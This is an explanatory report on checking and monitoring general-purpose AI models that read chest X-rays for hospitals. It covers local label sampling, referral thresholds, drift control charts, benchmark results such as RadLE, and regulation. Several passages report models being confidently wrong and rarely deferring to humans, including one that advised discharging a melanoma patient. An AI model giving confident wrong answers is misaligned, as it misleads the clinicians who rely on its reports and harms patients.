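The two simple methods beat the adaptive choice, but we can't tell from the data which of them is better. Their advantage over methods that rely more on other hospitals came mostly from MIMIC-CXR, and with only three institutions it could be due to chance.

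The Beta-Binomial intervals were too narrow. They were meant to contain the result 95% of the time but did so 87% of the time, and only 78% at MIMIC-CXR. The hospital should therefore expect such an interval to be too narrow, particularly if its patients differ greatly from those at the tested hospital.

Local labels were still far better than none. Based on the other two sites, one model's answers at a new site should have agreed with the labels 97.0% of the time, but they agreed only 60.2% of the time. The difference in prevalence between the sites probably explains much of this gap.

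### Stretching the labels with predictions

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes another way to reduce the number of expert labels needed. The method makes an estimate from a model's predictions on many cases, then corrects it using a small random sample labelled by experts. Suppose a language model labels the reports for all 20,000 films and marks 2.9% as showing an effusion. Experts then label 1,000 random films and find 21 effusions, where the language model had marked 30. The language model's rate is 0.9 points too high, so the corrected prevalence is 2.9% − 0.9% = 2.0%.

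To estimate sensitivity, the hospital would do this twice, once for the share of films that have an effusion and once for the share of films that have an effusion and that the imaging model flagged. Dividing the second share by the first gives the sensitivity. Treating the language model's labels as correct would be a mistake, because doing so produced an interval that missed the true value in every application in the original paper.

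*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that combining predictions with expert labels reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the two. Using the imaging model's own flags as the predictions, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, would reduce the number needed to estimate effusion prevalence by about 53% at 20% prevalence but only 12% at 2%. Labels taken from reports, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, would reduce it by about 62% at 2% prevalence, so they are the better choice for a rare finding.

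With very few labels, the method can make an estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that for normally distributed data, an adaptive version helps only if the correlation is at least 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels, or 0.20 with 27 labels. Labels of "present" and "absent" don't follow a normal distribution, so this is only a rough guide.

### Making the decision

The hospital should check the model's performance on each finding separately. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, found 64% of infiltrates (hazy patches in the lung) but none of 432 pneumothoraces.

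A simple rule is to use the model for a finding if the whole 95% interval for sensitivity lies above the limit, and not to use it if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes the limit, the hospital labels a second batch, whose size it fixed in advance. Suppose the limit is 80%, and the model finds 126 of 139 effusions (91%, interval 85% to 95%) and 40 of 60 pneumothoraces (67%, interval 54% to 77%). The hospital can then use the model for effusion but not for pneumothorax, even though both results fall within the predicted ranges.

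If the sample is small, the check can be inconclusive even for a good model. A model with a true sensitivity of 0.90 will pass this rule about 90% of the time with 139 positive films, but only about 44% of the time with 60.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and number of flags are within the limits | Deploy |
| One finding or one machine fails | Restrict use to the rest |
| The model ranks films well but flags too many or too few | Change the threshold or prompt, then test again |
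| Sensitivity is too low and no change helps | Decline |

If the hospital restricts the model to effusion, it should remove pneumothorax from the prompt and the display, or a doctor may take the absence of a flag as reassurance that the patient has no pneumothorax. To restrict the model to certain machines, the hospital needs enough positive films from each machine. If two machines each contribute 70 of the films with an effusion, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for each machine, instead of 5 for the two combined.

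If the model gives no graded score, the hospital can change only the prompt, which may just trade one kind of error for another. When HuatuoGPT-Vision had to answer in one word, it found 79% of lung nodules instead of almost none, but false alarms rose by about as much. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found no pneumothorax with any of four prompts. After any change, the hospital needs to test on new films, because the best of ten prompts on one sample will have scored well partly by luck.

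*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for managing medical AI, adds that a successful silent trial doesn't by itself justify deploying the model. It calls for named clinical and technical owners and a way to switch the system off. A silent trial also can't show how radiologists will respond to the flags. If the model passes, the hospital could start with one ward, where radiologists still read every film and can report whether the flags help.

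## Catching failures after deployment

Even if the model passes its local check for effusion, some failures will still occur after the hospital starts using it, because the forecast covered only the changes somebody thought of and the labelled sample covers only the weeks when the hospital collected it. The hospital can look for these failures film by film, before anyone acts on an answer, and watch for changes over weeks and months.

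### Checking the image first

Cheng and colleagues found that general-purpose models often fail to warn that a film is unreadable. A hospital can therefore use a separate program to check each film before the model interprets it.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that scores the quality of chest X-rays, developed and tested on 21,862 films from 39 centres in seven countries. The program standardises the brightness, removes burned-in text and crops the borders before scoring each image. On outside data, it caught 34.0% of the poor images and wrongly rejected 3.3% of the good ones. At those rates, if 50 of every 1,000 bedside films were poor, it would stop 17 of them, along with about 31 good films.

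The low figure comes mostly from scratches and missing pixels. When the team left out images with those faults, the score flagged every remaining poor image, including blurred, low-contrast and over-sharpened ones. The hospital could therefore use it to detect blur, which can hide the edge of a collapsed lung, but would need another check for a damaged detector.

Removing text would also remove an "ICU" stamp that the model might use as a shortcut. The program cleared all the text from 88.5% of films and left some behind on 2.7%; the other films had no text. But on about one film in 200, it misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as text and painted over part of the lung. Before relying on text removal, the hospital would have to repeat its paired-image test with this step included.

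Selby and colleagues built the program to clean up research collections, not to check films as they arrive. It took about 17 seconds per film, even with 100 processors. They also found that the information stored with the films was unreliable. The field they checked to find a film's view was informative in only 56.5% of cases, and in 2.9% of those it would have labelled a side view as frontal. A rule such as "send only frontal films" should therefore use the image as well as the file's description.

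A strict check also causes problems, as the Thai eye clinics found when Google's system rejected many of their photos. The hospital should send rejected films to a radiologist and count them, because a rising number of rejections may be the first sign of a faulty machine.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A sharp film can still differ from everything in the test set. It might show a child, or a chest with a lung removed. To find such films, the hospital can pass every film through an open vision encoder, measure how far its features lie from those of the test films, and refer the most distant ones to a radiologist. This works alongside any frontier model because it doesn't need access to that model's features.

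An encoder's output reflects the site and device as well as the anatomy, so a detector of unfamiliar films might flag nearly every film from the new hospital's machine if its reference films come from the hospital where the model was tested. The new hospital should instead use its own labelled sample as the reference. The detector would then flag films that differ from the local ones on which the model's accuracy has been measured.

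Detecting unfamiliar films also won't catch every error, because a model may well miss a faint effusion on a film that looks ordinary. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* that methods designed to find unfamiliar images often do poorly at finding errors, and vice versa. In their tests on CLIP, the model's plain confidence was often better at finding errors than more elaborate scores designed to detect unfamiliar images.

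Their own method combines CLIP's confidence with a measure of how closely a new image resembles the class that CLIP chose. It represents each class by the average features of 16 labelled examples. If CLIP calls a dog a seaplane, the image will look little like the average seaplane, so the combined confidence drops. The method improved error detection on a range of everyday and satellite images, but it may not work on effusions, because sick and healthy chests look much more alike than dogs and seaplanes do.

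### Referring uncertain cases

Referral means passing a case to a human instead of acting on the model's answer. The usual rule is to refer every case on which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer answers, and if confidence is informative, a smaller share of those answers will be wrong. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Share of 1,000 films answered | Wrong answers, tested hospital | Error rate | Wrong answers, new hospital | Error rate |
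|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 180 | 18% |
| 90% | 63 | 7% | 144 | 16% |
| 70% | 28 | 4% | 105 | 15% |
| 50% | 10 | 2% | 70 | 14% |

At the tested hospital, referring 30% of the films cuts the error rate among the rest from 10% to 4%. At the new hospital, referring the same share cuts it only from 18% to 15%, because the model has high confidence in many of its errors there. A hospital needs labelled local films to learn which of these results to expect.

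A study of chest films in *Scientific Reports* gives a real example. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, the researchers used a specialised network that makes a separate decision for each finding, so it can report an effusion and refer the question of pneumothorax on the same film. It refers a finding when the entropy of its estimated probability p is too high:

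H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 at a probability of 50%, about 0.47 at 90% and about 0.19 at 3%. When the network answered only 70% of the questions on the NIH films, its balanced error (the average of its error rates on films with and without the finding) was 25% to 36% lower than when it answered them all, and its balanced accuracy was 0.07 to 0.09 higher. These figures imply that its balanced error on the questions it answered was still between 12% and 27%. Answering fewer questions also improved accuracy on collections from other hospitals, which is encouraging for a move to a new site.

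Referring films by entropy can miss rare findings. If the network assigns a 3% probability of effusion to a film that shows one, the entropy is low and the hospital doesn't refer the film. The hospital could instead refer every film with an effusion probability between, say, 2% and 60%. This would catch more of the effusions the network misses but send radiologists many more films without an effusion.

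*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system that indicates how reliable its own reading is. The system had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. The other 5.4% of women with negative results had cancer. Fewer than 1% of all women in ordinary screening have cancer, so the 94.6% figure doesn't apply there.

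The benefit of referral also depends on how accurately radiologists read the referred cases. In the invented table, the model answers 700 films at the tested hospital, with 28 errors, and refers 300. If radiologists are wrong on 5% of the referred films, the total is 28 + 15 = 43 errors, compared with 100 without referral. But the referred films are the difficult ones, and if radiologists are wrong on 20% of them, the total is 88, so referral avoids only 12 errors instead of 57.

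Doctors may not notice that they are struggling. Guetta (2026), in the Hebrew article *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, describes an Israeli study in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays but remained very confident. The model's explanation can also mislead them. In a chest imaging study summarised in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better explanations from a language model led readers to reject fewer of its correct suggestions but accept more of its wrong ones. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The hospital could ask the radiologist to read a referred film before seeing the model's answer.

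### Whether frontier models know when to refer

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) tests frontier models on hard cases. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, published the first version in September 2025. It has 50 difficult cases, each a single image with one clear diagnosis, and 13 of them are X-rays. The team tested five models through their ordinary web pages in August 2025:

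| Reader | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 83% | 75% to 90% |
| Four trainees | 45% | 39% to 52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20% to 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19% to 39% |
| o3 | 23% | 14% to 33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6% to 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0% to 3% |

These cases were much harder than a typical bedside film, so the scores can't be used to estimate the models' accuracy on effusion. The prompt also required a single diagnosis with no statement of uncertainty, so the first version couldn't show whether the models could identify cases to refer.

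RadLE 2.0, which was out by July 2026, measures whether models are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it tests 16 models on 200 cases. The models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A correct answer earns more points the more confident the model was, and a wrong answer loses as many. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Claude Fable 5, although it was nearly as accurate as the radiologists when confidence was ignored.

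A less accurate model can get a higher score, as an invented example shows. The maximum of 2,000 works out to 10 points per case. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. A second model that gets 100 right and 20 wrong, and answers "I don't know" on the other 80, scores 1,000 − 200 = 800.

Under RadLE's scoring rules, a fully confident answer is worth giving whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A hospital would want a much higher chance of being right before it let a model rule out a pneumothorax. A good RadLE score is therefore no evidence that the model's confidence is safe to use as a threshold for that finding.

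Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best of the models at handing cases over to a human, while the open and medical models tried to answer nearly everything and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. This is a drawback because many open models otherwise appeal to hospitals, which can run them on their own computers.

Later models still make confident mistakes on other hard images. In October 2026, a dermatologist gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 pictures of 200 skin lesions that doctors had thought worth a biopsy. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the two models chose the correct diagnosis from six options for 84 and 85 lesions (42%). A network with a 2015 design, which Lynch had tuned on public skin images, got 125 right (62%). Both frontier models called one melanoma harmless and advised discharging the patient. The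 older network had the advantage of training on similar pictures, which a hospital gives up when it chooses a general-purpose model.

### Inputs, outputs and labels

Checks on single films can miss a slow or sudden change that affects all of them slightly. To detect such a change, the hospital can monitor the films the model receives, the answers it gives, and a small but steady supply of new labels.

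Input monitoring compares recent films with earlier ones, for instance by their brightness or features. It needs no labels, but an alarm doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports cases in which the images shifted but the model did about as well as before. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives an example from Clalit, an Israeli health service that uses a model with 48 inputs to predict hospital admissions. In mid-2023, an alarm correctly showed that the values of one blood test had changed, but the model apparently gave that test too little weight for the change to matter.

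Accuracy can also fall without setting off an alarm that monitors the inputs. If the provider replaces the model, the model's answers change even though the films are the same. Or the hospital's radiologists may start to count small effusions they used to ignore, which changes the correct labels but not the films. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls this second kind of change concept drift, as opposed to covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relationship to the labels doesn't.

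A model can therefore lose accuracy without triggering an input alarm, and an alarm can go off when accuracy hasn't fallen. Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to whether the inputs have changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used chest films from before and after COVID-19 appeared, and found that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect the change in the films. Detection also depended heavily on how many films the monitor compared.

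Output monitoring tracks the model's outputs, such as the share of films it flags or its average confidence. The pathology study argues that outputs are a more direct sign of trouble than inputs, and it proposes an index that falls when confidence drops sharply. Like estimating accuracy from confidence on unlabelled films, this index misses cases where the model is wrong with high confidence.

Measuring accuracy directly requires labels. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes labels as better suited to periodic audits than to real-time alarms, because someone has to produce them.

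| What happens at the hospital | Inputs | Share of films flagged | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| An X-ray software upgrade triples the false alarms | May change | Rises sharply | Show the loss |
| A new export setting hides thin lines, so the model misses pneumothoraces | Probably change | Barely falls | Show the loss, but slowly |
| The provider changes the model | Stay the same | May change | Show any loss |
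| More patients have effusions, and the model works as before | May change | Rises | Show no loss |

### A control chart for the chest films

A control chart shows whether this week's count is within its usual range. Suppose the new hospital takes 500 bedside films a week, 2% of which show an effusion, and the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. It will then flag about 9 films with an effusion and 49 without, which is 58 films or 11.6%. The standard limits are three standard errors either side of that rate:

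11.6% ± 3 × √(0.116 × 0.884 ÷ 500) = 11.6% ± 4.3%

The hospital should investigate if the model flags more than 79 films in a week or fewer than 37. If nothing has changed, chance alone will cause an alarm in about 0.3% of weeks. If the flag rate doubles, the chart will almost certainly show it in the first week. The rate more than doubled after the mammography software upgrade in Scotland. A rise to 15% has only about a three in ten chance of causing an alarm each week. Eight weeks in a row above the average would also be suspicious, since that happens less than 1% of the time when the flag rate is steady.

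Repeat films of the same patients will make the weekly count vary more than the formula allows and cause extra false alarms. The hospital can count one film per patient per week, or set the limits from how much the count varied during the silent trial.

False alarms also increase with the number of charts. Tracking two findings on ten machines takes 20 charts, which at a 0.3% false-alarm rate will produce a false alarm about every four months. That is tolerable, but the hospital couldn't cope with the alarms from a separate chart for every ward, age group and hour of the day.

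Combining all sites in one chart can hide a change at one of them. Suppose ten hospitals each have a flag rate of 11.6%, and the rate doubles at one of them. The combined rate rises only to about 12.8%, which is within the chart's limits for 5,000 films, so the chart will probably miss the change that week. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each site and a central system that combines their results. The paper tests this in a simulation with real breast scans.

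A chart of weekly flags is almost useless for detecting missed effusions. If sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.50, the model would flag 54 films a week instead of 58, and nobody would notice. The hospital can detect the drop using the new labels. At 10 effusions a week, it would have 40 labelled after a month, and the model should have flagged about 36 of them. If the model had flagged only 20, the loss would be obvious. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points would require the 139 effusions calculated earlier, which would take about 14 weeks to collect.

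The hospital can use its ordinary radiology reports to find most of the effusions the model missed. But radiologists now see the model's answers, and if they trust them, they may overlook the same effusions. A second radiologist should therefore read a few films each week without seeing the model's flags, including some on which neither the model nor the report mentioned an effusion.

Regular use of the model may also weaken radiologists' skills. In a Polish study that The Decoder describes, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI regularly, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterward. The study was observational, so other factors may have contributed. But a hospital that plans to rely on its radiologists when the model fails should periodically check that they still perform well without it.

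### Upgrades, new prompts and new model versions

Hospitals know about some changes in advance, such as a scanner upgrade, a reworded prompt or a new model version. Each of these can alter the model's answers as much as a move to another hospital, so the hospital should retest the model as it would at a new site before relying on the results.

A new model version can perform very differently from the one it replaces. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% on the 50 RadLE cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases with the same prompt that November. Three runs through the API scored 59%, 52% and 60%. Although the new version was better, any threshold or sensitivity measured on the old one would have been out of date.

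A new version of a model can also be less reliable than the old one. The Decoder reports that Grok 4.5 answers more questions correctly than its predecessor but also gives more false answers, because it is more confident when it is wrong. A hospital that kept its old confidence threshold after such an update would refer fewer cases even though the model made more errors.

Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. Datta and colleagues warn that providers may suddenly update the models behind their web pages, or give different users different settings as an experiment. GPT-5 scored 30% through the web page and 25% to 26% through the programming interface, depending on how long it reasoned. With 50 cases that gap could be chance, but the team also couldn't control the settings on the web page. A hospital should use the programming interface and request a specific dated version where the provider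 offers one.

A hospital can also send the model the same 200 stored films every week. Because the films are the same, any change in the answers must come from the model, the prompt or the software in between. If 4% of answers normally change when the hospital repeats the test, it should expect about 8 changes and investigate if there are more than 16. At the prices Güzel and colleagues paid, this would cost less than $2 a week.

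Running a model only once per film can make it look more dependable than it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, in families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but they met the paper's stricter test of consistency on only 85.8% of families on average. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. If a new version is advertised as better at reasoning, the hospital has little reason to assume that it will detect a faint pneumothorax any better.

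For each kind of alarm, the hospital should decide in advance who investigates and what happens to the model meanwhile. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of monitoring on chest films, notes that current health care guidance calls for linking monitoring to a declared response. A sensible investigation follows the order in the title, checking first whether the films have shifted, then whether the shift affects the model's answers, and then whether it does harm. If a shift doesn't change the answers, the hospital need only log it. If the flag rate has jumped, the hospital should pull a batch of recent films for labelling the same day, and if the model is missing pneumothorax or effusion cases, the hospital should switch it off for that finding.

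### What regulators and radiology societies expect

Rules for medical devices are designed for products with a stated purpose. In the United States, software marketed for diagnosing disease from X-rays is generally a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but not software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such a product for a particular use, for example flagging pneumothorax on frontal chest films. A frontier model has no single use, but if a company builds a pneumothorax detector on top of one and sells it, the FDA's rules apply to the detector.

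The FDA mainly regulates the companies that make and sell devices, so a hospital that writes its own prompt for a general-purpose model may be using it in a way that nobody has reviewed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* notes that the agency's guidance on medical software stresses continuing evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring in real use. The paper argues that such monitoring should become standard, which suggests that it isn't yet.

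Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can describe planned changes to its software in advance, along with the tests it will run, and then make those changes without a new application. This suits a company that trains its own model, but a company that uses another firm's model can't describe changes that firm hasn't decided on yet. It would need a fixed version of the model or enough notice to test each new one.

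The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after it goes on sale. A hospital that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and, as far as the hospital controls the images, make sure that they suit the system's purpose. Anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and that could include a hospital that sets up a chatbot to flag pneumothorax. The Act set August 2027 as the start date for these duties on medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so a hospital should check which date now applies.

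Radiology societies address hospitals more directly. In January 2024, five societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on buying and using AI, which covers evaluation before use and monitoring for loss of performance afterwards. The American College of Radiology runs a voluntary recognition programme that asks departments to keep a list of their AI tools, test them locally before use and monitor them.

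Much of this advice assumes a supplier who knows what the product is for and can answer questions about it. With a general-purpose model, the hospital has to get a contract that guarantees a fixed version, notice before that version is withdrawn, and enough overlap between the old and new versions to run both on the same films.
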